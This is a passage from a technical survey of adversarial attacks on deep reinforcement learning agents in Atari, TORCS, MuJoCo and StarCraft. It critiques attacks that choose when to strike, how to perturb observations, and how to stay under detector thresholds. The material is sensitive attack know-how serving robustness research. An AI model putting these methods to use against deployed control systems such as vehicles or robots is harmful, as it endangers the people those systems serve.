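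Sun and colleagues keep the earlier division between when to attack and how to attack, and they use the Carlini-Wagner method for how. Their two attacks differ in how they choose when to attack. The critical point attack forecasts the result of each possible mistake, and the antagonist attack learns from experience which mistakes are damaging.

### Forecasting the cost of a mistake

The critical point attack relies on a prediction model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The attacker trains it on recorded play to minimise the squared error of its one-step predictions, and gets longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in.

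At step $t$, the attacker first forecasts $M$ steps ahead on the assumption that it does nothing. The victim's own policy supplies the actions, and the result is a baseline state $s_{t+M}$. The attacker then lists every sequence of $N$ actions that it could force on the victim, starting now. For each one it makes another forecast, using the forced actions for the first $N$ steps and the victim's own choices for the remaining $M-N$, which leads to a state $s'_{t+M}$. A divergence function $T$, which the attacker has to write by hand for each task, measures how bad a state is for the victim. The danger metric compares the two outcomes:

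$$\mathrm{DAM} = \big|\,T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})\,\big|$$

If this exceeds a threshold $\Delta$, the attacker forces that sequence over the next $N$ steps. If no sequence passes, the attacker repeats the procedure at step $t+1$.

Unlike the preference gap, the forecast ends with $M-N$ steps in which the victim can recover, so a mistake it would quickly correct gets a low score.

Sun and colleagues first tried using the reward for $T$ so that they wouldn't have to design it by hand, but the predicted rewards became less accurate as the forecast got longer. For Pong and Breakout, a game in which the paddle must keep a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen, they instead multiplied the distance between ball and paddle by the probability that the ball is heading for the victim's edge, because a large distance is harmless while the ball is moving away. They set both $N$ and $M$ to 2 in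 these games, since a missed ball is apparent immediately and the paddle could still reach the ball after a single forced step.

In the Atari games, the model predicts the contents of the console's memory, which include the positions of the ball and the paddle as numbers. This is much easier than predicting video, but the attacker has to read the emulator's memory as well as the victim's network. To forecast the victim's second action, the attacker also has to show the victim the second screen, which the model doesn't produce. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they got round this.

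### One wrong turn of the wheel

Their driving experiment uses TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The victim is a DDPG agent that receives sensor readings, such as the car's speed and distance from the centre of the road, and outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1. $T$ is the distance from the centre. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), the manual for a TORCS competition, places the centre line at 0 and the edges at 1 and −1. Sun and colleagues set $N=1$ and $M=3$, so the attacker forces one steering angle and looks at where the car is three steps later. It tries 200 angles, 0.01 apart.

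Suppose that at step 64 the attacker forecasts that an undisturbed car will be 0.05 from the centre at step 67. With a slightly wrong angle, the forecast is 0.12, because the victim has almost corrected the error by then, and the danger metric is 0.07. With a hard turn, the forecast is 0.93 and the metric is 0.88. If the threshold $\Delta$ is 0.82, only the hard turn passes it, so the attacker forces that turn. In Sun and colleagues' own illustration, no angle passed the threshold at step 36, but one did at step 64, so the attacker struck then.

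Across 2,000 episodes with different thresholds, the attack did the most damage at a $\Delta$ of about 0.82, where the car usually hit something or went out of control. With a lower threshold, the attacker tends to use its strike on an error that the victim survives, and with a higher one it may never find an opportunity to strike. The effective thresholds ranged from 9 to 56 in Pong and from 23 to 43 in Breakout. The attacker therefore still has to tune a threshold, as in the timed attack, although distance from the centre of the road is easier to reason about than a difference in probability.

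To test the forecasts, Sun and colleagues took one recorded drive, forced the candidate angles at each step in the simulator, and noted whether the car crashed. The danger metric, with 0.5 as the limit of safety, predicted the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. This figure is hard to judge, because a model that always predicted safety would score 80% if only a fifth of the combinations of step and angle ended in a crash. An attacker with a single strike mostly needs to know how often a predicted crash happens, which accuracy doesn't measure.

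The length of a step also matters, because one wrong steering angle held for a fifth of a second is a much bigger intervention than one held for 20 milliseconds, although both count as one step. Sun and colleagues don't give the duration, but a step in this experiment probably lasted a good deal longer than one simulator update, with the victim holding each steering angle in the meantime. In the competition software, the simulator updates the car's sensors every 20 milliseconds. On a road 10 metres wide, 0.82 is about 4 metres, and a car that moved this far sideways in three updates would be sliding at nearly 250 km/h.

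### Flaws in the danger metric

Because the danger metric uses an absolute value, it can lead the attacker to help the car. Suppose the car is already sliding towards the outside of a corner and will be 0.90 from the centre in three steps, while one of the 200 angles would bring it back to 0.05. The metric for this angle is 0.85, which is above the threshold, so the attacker would use its only strike to save the car. A competent driver is rarely that far from the centre, so this probably happened very few times, if at all. An attacker can avoid the problem by dropping the absolute value and requiring $T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})$ to exceed $\Delta$.

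Sun and colleagues' algorithm returns the first sequence that passes the threshold, at the first step where one exists, although they describe their attacker as choosing the most damaging sequence. A more damaging sequence may come later in the list, or a better moment later in the episode. The algorithm also doesn't count strikes. It forces another $N$ actions whenever another sequence passes, so an attacker who wants to stay within the cap has to stop it after the first success. Choosing the most damaging sequence in the list and stopping after the first success would each take a line or two of code.

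Enumeration is harder to fix, because the number of sequences is the number of possible actions raised to the power $N$. Pong has six actions, so there are 36 sequences of two and 7,776 of five. The 200 steering angles give 40,000 sequences of two and 8 million of three. With $M=3$, the attacker makes about 600 one-step predictions before every decision at $N=1$, and would need up to 120,000 at $N=2$. A small network can handle 600 in batches, but the competition server waits only 10 milliseconds for a driver's reply before it repeats the last action, and a Carlini-Wagner search would have to fit into the same interval.

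The attacker would have even more action sequences to search for a walking robot. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has six joints. With just ten settings per joint, there would be a million possible actions at a single step and $10^{30}$ five-step sequences. Sun and colleagues report no critical point results for robots of this kind.

### Training a second agent to choose the moment

The antagonist attack avoids both the enumeration and the handwritten divergence function. The attacker trains a second agent, the antagonist, whose policy takes the current state and returns a number $p_t$ between 0 and 1 and an action $a'_t$. If $p_t$ is above 0.5 and the attacker has strikes left, it perturbs the observation to make the victim take $a'_t$. Otherwise it leaves the victim alone.

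The antagonist's reward at each step is the negative of the victim's:

$$r^{\mathrm{adv}}_t = -r_t$$

Because the antagonist learns to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards over an episode, it can account for delayed consequences without forecasting them. If one wrong step makes a robot fall over two seconds later, the lost reward will eventually raise $p_t$ for states like the one where it made the mistake. During training, the attacker plays whole episodes against the fixed victim, crafts a perturbation at every strike, and updates the antagonist from the results. A counter blocks further strikes once it reaches $N$. Sun and colleagues trained a separate antagonist for each value of $N$ from 1 to 5.

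The antagonist's input doesn't include the number of strikes left, which could make its attacks less effective. Suppose an episode offers a modest opportunity early on and two excellent ones later. With three strikes left, the antagonist should use the first opportunity, but with two left, it should wait. It receives the same state in both cases, so it has to make the same choice. Adding the number of remaining strikes to its input would probably solve this.

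In Pong and Breakout, the antagonist had to attack three times per life to make the victim fail, one more than the critical point attack. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the antagonist's lack of domain knowledge, since it has to learn by exploring what the critical point attack gets directly from a handwritten function.

They also tested it on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, against PPO agents. It needed one strike in Hopper (a one-legged robot), two in InvertedPendulum (a pole balanced on a cart), three in Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and five in HalfCheetah, although the abstract gives the number as fewer than five. Each count is the number of strikes that reduced the return "significantly", but Sun and colleagues don't define how large a reduction that is.

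Some of the differences probably come from the tasks' rules for ending an episode. In the usual versions of Hopper, Walker2d and InvertedPendulum, the episode ends when the robot or pole falls, so the victim can lose all later reward through a single mistake. A HalfCheetah episode continues whatever the runner does, so the victim can recover from a stumble and collect more reward. The number of strikes an attack needs therefore depends on how easily the victim can recover in that task, as well as on how good the attacker is.

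Sun and colleagues say that a MuJoCo step takes about 4 milliseconds, so the attacker can break the victim within 20 milliseconds. This assumes consecutive strikes, but the antagonist can spread them over the episode. The 4-millisecond figure also looks too low. In the usual versions of these tasks, each decision lasts 8 milliseconds in Hopper and Walker2d and 50 in HalfCheetah, where five strikes would take at least a quarter of a second.

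### Two steps compared with what?

Lin and colleagues' timed attack needed 25% of an episode, averaged over five Atari games. Of those games, only Pong appears in the later study by Sun and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues never attacked Breakout or TORCS. The one or two steps in the later results are usually compared with this 25%. Sun and colleagues make the comparison themselves and wrongly say that the 25% applies to the same tasks.

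Sun and colleagues also reran the timed attack on their own victims, which makes for a better comparison.

| Task | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack | Timed attack, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 steps | 3 steps per life | 6 steps (9.0%) |
| Breakout | 2 steps | 3 steps per life | 5 steps (4.5%) |
| TORCS | 1 step | no result | about 80 steps (20%) |

In the Atari games, the timed attack did much better than its reputation suggests. It needed 2.5 to 3 times as many strikes as the critical point attack and about twice as many as the antagonist attack. The saving from those two attacks is worthwhile, but far smaller than the difference between two steps and a quarter of a game.

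The percentages also imply that these tests were short. If six steps are 9.0% of the total, the Pong test lasted about 67 steps, or four to five seconds at the usual 15 decisions per second. The five steps in Breakout imply a total of about 111. Two strikes therefore presumably made the victim lose one point in Pong, where a game continues until one side has 21. Making the victim lose every point would take about 42 strikes, or 3% of the steps if the rallies all last about as long.

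The gap is far larger in TORCS, where one strike had the same effect as about 80 from the timed attack. The timed attack can't handle a continuous steering angle, so for this comparison Sun and colleagues used A3C to train a new victim that chooses among seven fixed angles. They then compared where on the track each attack tended to strike. The danger metric was high as the car approached and went round a corner, where the car is unstable and one wrong input can throw it off the road. The preference gap was high on the straight before the corner.

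They explain that the victim earns more reward on a straight, where it can drive fast down the middle, so it strongly prefers the right action there. But a mistake on a straight does less damage, because the car has room to steer back. The choice among seven angles may add to the effect. On a straight only one angle is clearly right, while in a corner two neighbouring angles may do almost equally well and split the probability between them. The victim is then less sure of its action where an error is most dangerous, and an attacker who relies on the preference gap wastes much of its effort on the straight.

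### Does the choice of moment matter?

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues compared their attacks with strikes at random moments. Yu, Chen and Lin (2023), in *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents*, did. Their attacker is a close relative of the antagonist. It learns by DQN when to strike, but it doesn't choose the wrong action, which it leaves to plain FGSM with a budget of 0.01 on the newest frame only. Instead of a cap it has a price: each strike costs it $\lambda$, so its reward is

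$$r'_t = -r_t - \lambda b_t$$

where $b_t$ is 1 if it strikes and 0 if it doesn't. Yu and colleagues prove that a suitable price leads to the same best policy as a given limit on strikes. The price also removes the problem with the hidden counter, since the attacker no longer has to know how many strikes remain.

They attacked DQN victims in four Atari games and tuned the other methods to strike as often as the learned attacker. The value rule in the table, which Kos and Song had used in Pong, strikes when the victim predicts a high return. The figures are average returns over ten episodes, so lower means more damage.

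| Game | Attack rate | Random moments | Value rule | Preference gap | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.9% | 15.4 | 15.7 | −11.4 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1,292 | 1,018 | 398 | 103.5 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 978 | 662 | 746 | 362 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 8,981 | 7,014 | 3,495 | 446 |

In Pong, the victim scored 18.4 when unattacked, so random strikes hardly affected it, while the learned attacker made it lose every point of every game. The learned attacker's attack rate was 3.9%, close to the 3% implied by Sun and colleagues' two strikes per point. Timing strikes by the preference gap worked better than random timing in all four games, which supports Lin and colleagues' basic idea. The value rule did no better than random timing in Pong, although it had worked well for Kos and Song against a different victim.

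In Pong and Space Invaders, the learned attacker struck at moments with small preference gaps as well as large ones, so it hadn't just rediscovered the preference gap. Yu and colleagues show why this can be right with a small decision tree in which the victim makes three decisions and the attacker can strike twice. The best plan is to strike at the first and third decisions, but both older rules pick the second and third, where the victim's estimates differ more. The first strike does little harm by itself, but it leads the victim to a state where the last strike does more.

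With $N=2$, the critical point attack would also miss this plan, because it considers only strikes on consecutive steps. With $N=3$, it could find the plan by including the victim's own action as the middle one, but this would require a longer list. The antagonist doesn't have this problem because it can leave gaps between its strikes.

Penalising each attack with a weight $\lambda$ is less convenient than capping the number of attacks. In Pong, attackers trained with a $\lambda$ of 1 or 10 never attacked, while those trained with 0.1 attacked on 5.3% of steps after the same 10 million frames of training. Yu and colleagues suggest starting with a $\lambda$ equal to the return that the victim could lose, divided by the number of steps in an episode. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) goes back to using limits. To find critical states, it trains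 a policy that chooses when to replace the victim's action with a random one, and it penalises that policy for intervening at too many states or too few. The lower limit presumably keeps the policy from learning to do nothing. The paper uses the critical states to train a hostile opponent, so it doesn't report how many altered observations would be enough.

Replacing the handwritten $T$ with a learned one can also improve the critical point attack. The planner in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* predicts the loss in Q-value for attacks that begin at any of the next 20 steps, while Sun and colleagues look only two or three steps ahead.

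### What the attacker has to know

Sun and colleagues' attackers need full access to the victim's network to compute the perturbations and, in the critical point attack, to make the forecasts. Yu and colleagues tested how well the attack works without that access. They computed the perturbations using another pretrained agent with the same architecture but a different random start. In Pong, the attacker still reduced the victim's return to −17.2 by striking on 3.1% of steps. In the other three games, none of the methods did better than random timing. These attackers were trained for only 10 million frames, and more training might have helped.

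An attack with few strikes is especially vulnerable to this problem. If each perturbation works 70% of the time, the uniform attack still causes many wrong actions, but an attacker who needs two successes in a row gets them only 49% of the time. When an attempt fails, the attacker has to wait for another chance and use more strikes.

### How large were the changes?

Sun and colleagues want their perturbations to be small as well as few, but they report neither a perturbation budget nor an average size under any norm. The Carlini-Wagner method searches for a small change, but without a limit it will return a large one if nothing smaller works. Lin and colleagues used a limit of 0.007 and Yu and colleagues 0.01, so readers can at least judge the size of those perturbations. Sun and colleagues' attack may need fewer perturbations because each one is larger.

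This matters most in TORCS, where the car's observation is a list of sensor readings rather than an image, so the attacker can't rely on changes too faint to see. To make the victim turn hard on a straight road, the attacker might have to shift the car's reported position by a metre or more, which a comparison with a second sensor could reveal in a single step.

The method for continuous actions is also incomplete. Sun and colleagues define a successful perturbation as one that gives the target action the highest score among the victim's outputs. But a DDPG driver outputs a steering angle and a PPO walker outputs a value for each joint, and neither output is a set of scores for different actions. An attacker could instead minimise the distance between the victim's output and the target action. Sun and colleagues may have done this, but they don't give the formula or report how close the victim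 came to the intended action. They criticise the timed attack for working only with discrete actions, but their own perturbation formula has the same limitation.

### Stealth and efficiency as step counts

Sun and colleagues call their attacks stealthy mainly because the attacks alter few steps, but they never ran a detector. Two years later, in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) treated this untested assumption as a finding, citing the study to conclude that an anomaly detector will struggle when the number of attacks is small enough.

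Li and colleagues then built the assumption into a score. Their attacker also learns when to strike, and they rate it by

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_s - r_a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_{\mathrm{ltr}}$$

where $r_s$ is the share of strikes that change the victim's action, $r_a$ is the attack rate, and $r_{\mathrm{ltr}}$ is the damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The score does reward restraint. Of three attacks on Pong, one struck on 56% of steps and left the victim with a return of −9.4, and another struck on 4% and left it with −11.4. They scored 0.58 and 0.86. But an attacker who changes one harmless action in a thousand steps and does no damage scores about 0.5. So does one who strikes at every step, changes every action and ruins the episode completely. A detector would presumably have no trouble telling these two apart.

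"Efficient" also refers to the number of altered observations. Ilahi and colleagues' survey calls both attacks sample efficient, which is true only if the samples are the strikes. Sun and colleagues used about 20 million frames to train the prediction model and another 5 million to test it. At 60 frames per second, 20 million frames would be more than 90 hours of Atari play. They took the frames from the victim's own training run, which an outside attacker would rarely have, though anyone with a copy of the game could record similar play. Each MuJoCo antagonist took 8 million frames to train. An attacker who doesn't know how many strikes a task requires, and trains one antagonist for each limit from one to five strikes, would need 40 million.

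## Spending less: fewer pixels, one frame, one window, fewer agents, less computation

The number of attacked steps is only one measure of what an attack requires. A single strike may still require the attacker to alter every pixel, run thousands of trial computations or reach the victim's input at exactly the right moment. Several groups have tried to reduce these other requirements, but the attacker usually has to give up something else in return.

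### A few pixels in a few frames

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, combined three restrictions. Their attacker changes only a handful of pixels, strikes only in selected frames, and can't look inside the victim's network, although it can show the victim any image and read off the probability of each action. For a strike on frame $s$, it searches for pixel positions and brightness values that maximise

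$$D = \max_{j \neq o} \pi(a_j \mid s+\delta) - \pi(a_o \mid s+\delta)$$

where $a_o$ is the action the victim prefers on the clean frame. Suppose the victim gives "right" a probability of 0.70 and "left" 0.20, so $D$ is −0.50. A bright pixel that changes these to 0.46 and 0.41 raises $D$ to −0.05. The victim still moves right, but the attacker knows it is getting closer. Once $D$ is positive, another action has overtaken "right" and the search stops. The search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best two of ten candidates and produces new ones by mixing and mutating. It can query the victim up to 400 times per frame.

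The attacker picks its frames by entropy, which measures how evenly the victim spreads its probability over the $m$ actions:

$$\zeta_t = -\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(a_i)\ln p(a_i)$$

It attacks when $\zeta_t$ is below a threshold, for the same reason as the timed attack. Pong's duplicate actions can make this rule inaccurate too, because when a victim splits its probability between two identical "up" actions, its preference for moving up seems weaker than it is.

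Qu and colleagues attacked victims trained with four algorithms on six Atari games. On most games, altering four of the 7,056 pixels in every frame with below-average entropy ruined the victim almost completely. On Breakout, altering one pixel cut the return by more than half for all four algorithms. With a stricter entropy threshold, six one-pixel strikes in a Breakout game of about 535 frames cut a DQN victim's score from 224 points to 13.7. The player has five lives, so this is barely more than one strike per life. At the same threshold, the attacker struck a PPO victim 27 times.

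They call the attacks practically imperceptible, but did not test them on viewers or a detector. The altered pixel can take any brightness from black to white, so an attack that is nearly minimal under $L_0$ may still be as large as possible under $L_\infty$. The Breakout ball is only a pixel or two across at this resolution, so a single bright pixel might work by looking like a second ball, much as the best perturbation in Huang and colleagues' Pong example did.

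### One frame and a delayed mistake

The attacker in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) cannot query the victim either. It has no access to the victim's network, training method or training environment, and can only watch the victim play. The researchers used 500 recorded episodes of each game to train a network to predict the victim's next ten actions, with 82% accuracy in Space Invaders and 97% in Pong. The attacker then computes perturbations against this network, hoping that they also work on the victim.

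Because the imitation predicts several actions ahead, the attacker can alter one frame to change a later action. Zhao and colleagues call this a time-bomb attack. They imagine an attacker who wants an autonomous truck full of explosive fuel to crash in five seconds, which leaves the attacker time to get out of the way. Their own delays were much shorter, since ten predicted actions allow a delay of at most nine decisions, or 0.6 seconds at the usual Atari rate.

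They measured success by how often the later action changed, which is a lenient test. Any early mistake sends the game down a different path, and the victim may act differently at step $t+n$ simply because it is in a different state. If a victim used six actions equally often, its actions in two unrelated games would differ at a given step 83% of the time. So the time bomb's success rate of over 70% in every game, at perturbation budgets above 0.7, isn't evidence of much control. Their main tests used a budget of 0.3, which lets each pixel change by 76 of 255 grey levels, so the attack changes few frames but is easy to see. It often did little harm to the score because the victim could collect its reward along the new path.

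When the goal was to lower the return, Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations calculated with FGSM and PGD on the imitation did little better than random noise of the same Euclidean size, even though they changed individual actions more often. They argue that earlier work should have used random noise as its baseline.

### One short window

Most attacks with few strikes assume that the attacker can reach the victim at every good opportunity. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider this unrealistic and object that many of these methods take too long to compute a perturbation. Their attack, SequΛ, is limited to a small number of consecutive steps. On simulated MuJoCo robots, it was as effective as attacks that could scatter their strikes. They also found that strikes at isolated key moments sometimes did too little damage.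 A plausible reason is that a walking robot can recover more easily from one bad step than from several in a row.

The antagonist attack needs a connection that stays open for the whole episode, while SequΛ needs one only briefly. Whether a burst of attacked steps is harder to notice than scattered ones depends on the detector. For example, a detector might add 3 to a suspicion score for each attacked step, subtract 1 for each normal step without going below zero, and raise an alarm above 10. Four attacked steps in a row would bring the score to 12 and trigger the alarm, while four spaced ten steps apart would never bring it above 3.

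### Which agent to attack

When several agents work as a team, the attacker can also limit how many it attacks. The attacker in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* changes actions rather than observations. It first attacks one randomly chosen agent, then over the next few steps attacks the teammates most likely to help that agent, for instance by healing or guarding it. To identify these teammates, it calculates how one learning update in response to the first attack would change each teammate's Q-values. It converts the old and new Q-values into probability distributions and selects the teammates with the largest KL divergence between the two.

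The researchers tested Wolfpack in StarCraft II, where the team must destroy an enemy force. Across six scenarios, undefended teams won an average of 98.7% of their battles when unattacked, 78.6% under random strikes, 69.6% under an earlier attack that hits one agent at a time, and 39.4% under Wolfpack. When the researchers tested the attack's parts separately in two of the scenarios, selecting helpers by KL divergence did more damage than selecting the nearest teammates, and planned timing did more than random timing.

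Counting only the attacked steps understates how many actions this attack changes. In the scenario with eight marines, it changes one action at the first step and three at each of the next three, for a total of ten in four steps. An attacker limited to one agent per step would change four. Win rates also vary widely around the average, from 10.4% in one scenario to 84.4% in another. The attack's only limits related to stealth are caps on steps and agents, which is understandable because it was designed mainly to train more robust teams.

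Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report more about stealth in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*. At each step, their attacker, AdapAM, chooses one agent and a target action for it. It learns both choices by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the team's. It can't read the agents' networks, so it trains imitations of them and runs a Carlini-Wagner search on the imitations. However, it can override the agents' actions while it is learning, so it isn't a weak attacker.

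The table compares three attacks on two StarCraft scenarios: AdapAM, random perturbations to every agent, and an attack on one fixed agent. All three attack at every step.

| Scenario | Who is attacked | Win rate left | Size of change ($L_\infty$) | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines | One agent, chosen each step | 0% | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 8 marines | All agents | 6% | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 8 marines | One fixed agent | 32% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
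| 27 marines against 30 | One agent, chosen each step | 28% | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 27 marines against 30 | All agents | 23% | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 27 marines against 30 | One fixed agent | 47% | 0.23 | 0.62 |

Choosing again at each step which agent to attack clearly helps. With 27 marines, attacking the whole team does slightly more damage, as it did in one other large-team scenario.

The detector looks for actions that are unlikely given the situation. F1 is the harmonic mean of its detection rate and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 falls when an attack is stealthier, but it also falls when the attacker alters a smaller share of actions. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.90 if the attacker alters half of all actions, but 0.64 if the attacker alters a tenth of them, although each altered action is just as easy to spot. This could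 explain part of AdapAM's advantage over the attack on all agents. AdapAM also has a lower F1 than the attack on a fixed agent, and that comparison is fairer because both attacks alter one agent per step. Chen and colleagues don't report detection and false-alarm rates separately, so an operator can't tell how many attacks would go undetected at a tolerable number of false alarms.

### Spreading a budget over time and engines

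Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the total size of the attack fixed and asked how best to distribute it. Their action attacks come in two forms. The myopic attacker may change each action by at most $b$. The look-ahead attacker has a single budget $B$ for a window of $H$ steps, which in one version means

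$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} \|\delta_k\| \le B$$

With $b = B/H$, both attackers have the same total allowance. Suppose $B$ is 3 and $H$ is 5, and the attacker would ideally make changes of size 2.0, 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The myopic attacker has to cut the first two to its per-step limit of 0.6, and leaves 1.3 of its allowance unused. The look-ahead attacker subtracts 0.25 from every change and drops those that fall below zero, so it makes changes of 1.75 and 1.25 and leaves the other three steps unchanged.

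To plan this, the attacker runs a copy of the environment forward from the current state, using the victim's network to estimate which changes would do damage. It then makes the first change and replans the rest of the window. In Lunar Lander, where the victim steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad, only the look-ahead attack lowered the return of a PPO victim at $B = 3$ and $H = 5$. At $B = 5$ the myopic attack also worked, but did less damage. The gap narrows at larger budgets because both attacks ruin the victim's performance.

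The look-ahead attack also showed which controls matter. In one episode, it stopped interfering with the sideways engines after step 270 and targeted only the vertical one. The lander had already touched down, but the attack made it lift off again and hover, burning fuel until time ran out.

The budgets are fairly large. Engine commands in this task run from −1 to 1, so an average change of 0.6 is 30% of the full range, and the attacker gets a new budget for every window. Lee and colleagues leave detectability to future work.

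### Preparing the perturbation in advance

An attacker can avoid computing anything during the episode if one perturbation works on every frame. CopyCAT already used a fixed mask for each target action. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, need only one because they accept any wrong action from the victim. They record one episode and keep the states where the victim's preferences are strongest. They go through these states one by one, and whenever the current perturbation fails to change the victim's action, they add the smallest extra change that does and clip the result to the budget. They stop when the perturbation works on 95% of the recorded states.

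For a DQN victim playing Pong, this preparation took 36 seconds. Adding the finished pattern to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for FGSM, and both fit within the roughly 16 milliseconds available. FGSM's main problem, which Hussenot and colleagues raised, is that it has to alter earlier frames that are already in the victim's memory. A ready-made pattern avoids this because it can be added to each frame as it arrives.

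On Pong, reducing the computation caused almost no loss of damage. With a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, the victim went from winning every point to losing every point, as it did under FGSM. Simulated walking robots were harder to attack and required a budget of around 0.2. But the attack adds the same pattern to every frame, so its attack rate is 100%.

The repetition had a mixed effect on detection. Tekgul and Marchal tried the frame-prediction defence of Lin, Liu and colleagues, which replaces the victim's action when it detects an attack. It fully restored the Pong score under FGSM at a budget of 0.01, but raised it only to about zero under the precomputed pattern. This may be because the defence makes its prediction from earlier frames, which already contain the pattern. Their own detector, which uses the victim's sequence of actions, caught all the attacks they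 tried.

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced computation for an attacker who can only query the victim. The standard way to estimate a gradient from queries is to nudge each input up and down, which takes 56,448 queries for four Atari frames. Their method starts with randomly chosen pixels and continues only around those that have a large effect. It also computes a perturbation from a few early frames and reuses it for the rest of the episode. They classify these reused perturbations as fast enough for real time. But when Tekgul and Marchal timed the white-box version on Pong, the one-off computation took 5.3 seconds, enough time for a victim to make about 80 decisions.

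Pan and colleagues also placed a printed patch in view of a toy robot that navigated by camera. The patch worked despite printing inaccuracies and changing viewing angles, and they believe this was the first such attack on a physical robot. A printed patch requires no access to the robot's software and no computation once it is in place. But the attacker can't switch it off between critical moments, and anyone in the room can see it.

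### What a combined score rewards

The score that Li and colleagues proposed in 2022 gives damage the same weight as the success rate of strikes minus the attack rate. In Pong, where scores span 42 points, lowering the attack rate by one percentage point therefore raises the score as much as taking another 0.42 points from the victim. Li and colleagues give no reason for this weighting, and an attacker facing a strict detector would presumably give up far more damage to avoid a strike.

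The size of the perturbation doesn't count, which affects their results. On Pong, their learned timing scored 0.98 with PGD and 0.15 with the Carlini-Wagner method, although in their example frame the Carlini-Wagner perturbation was less than half as large. They suggest that such small changes made it hard for the attacker to learn when to attack. This can't be the whole explanation, because a baseline with no learned timing scored only 0.04 with Carlini-Wagner. Many of the perturbations probably failed to change the action.

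The score is higher for attacks that strike rarely, whether or not anybody would notice the strikes. Qu and colleagues' attack on Breakout scores about 0.96 if each of its six strikes changed the victim's action, even though the altered pixel may have jumped from black to white. Tekgul and Marchal's pattern made a Pong victim lose every point with changes of two or three grey levels, but it can't score above 0.50 because it is present in every frame.

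### Why the numbers do not form a ranking

Counts of strikes from different papers are just as hard to compare. Qu and colleagues needed six strikes on Breakout to ruin a whole game of five lives, while Jianwen Sun and colleagues' critical point attack needed two, apparently to make the victim lose one life. Attack rates are also hard to compare, because they divide the number of strikes by the number of steps played. Qu and colleagues found that attacked games end sooner, so an attack that kills the victim quickly has a higher rate than a slower attack with the same number of strikes.

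Victims also differ in how well they tolerate noise, even when they play the same game. Zhao and colleagues report that perturbations with a Euclidean norm of 0.8 made a DQN victim fail at Pong, and that random noise worked about as well as calculated perturbations. A norm of 0.8 spread evenly over a frame changes each pixel by roughly 0.01. Tekgul and Marchal added random noise of up to 0.01 to their DQN victim's frames and saw no significant loss in performance. An attack that looked powerful against the first victim might have succeeded mostly because that victim tolerated noise poorly.

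The budgets also have no common unit. A change of 0.12 to a marine's list of readings, 0.01 to a pixel and 0.6 to an engine command are alike only in that each paper counts them against the attacker's budget. Chen and colleagues avoid some of these problems by running five attacks against the same teams, but those attacks still differ in how many agents they alter and by how much.

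## Maximum damage within a size limit: attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Budgets from different tasks have no common unit, but within a single task we can ask exactly how much damage any attacker could do if no observation may change by more than $\epsilon$. The attackers in this line of work mostly ignore timing. They perturb every observation (an attack rate of 100%) and limit only the size of each change.

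### Why the worst next action is not the worst attack

Making the victim take the action with the lowest $Q$ at every step may not do the most damage, because $Q$ is the victim's expected return if the attacker doesn't interfere again after that action.

Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching its goal. At a junction it can walk straight on, brake, or take a path along a ledge. Braking once makes it late, so $Q$ is 6. The ledge is a slight detour, and an undisturbed robot never falls off it, so $Q$ is 9. The short-sighted attacker makes the robot brake at every step, which leaves it with a return of 0. An attacker who plans ahead picks the ledge despite its higher $Q$, then makes the robot step off it for a return of −20.

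In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Yanchao Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call the short-sighted attackers myopic and prove that four types of earlier attack can all miss the strongest one. Their Atari results are consistent with this. In six of seven games with DQN victims, an attack that aimed for the lowest-$Q$ action did less damage than one that only pushed the victim away from its preferred action. Their budgets were tiny, though, so the lowest-$Q$ action may often have been out of reach.

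### The attack as a learning problem

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Huan Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formulation of the problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds an attacker $\nu$ to the ordinary decision process. In state $s$, the victim sees $\nu(s)$ and acts on it, but the environment transitions from the true $s$. The attacker can only substitute observations from a set $B(s)$, which usually contains everything within $\epsilon$ of $s$.

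If the victim's policy $\pi$ is fixed, its value under the strongest attacker satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

Here $p$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. The false observation $\hat s$ affects only the victim's choice of action. The term $\tilde V(s')$ accounts for the attacker still being there at the next step, which $Q$ leaves out. In the robot example, $\tilde V$ on the ledge is −20, so the ledge no longer looks harmless from the junction.

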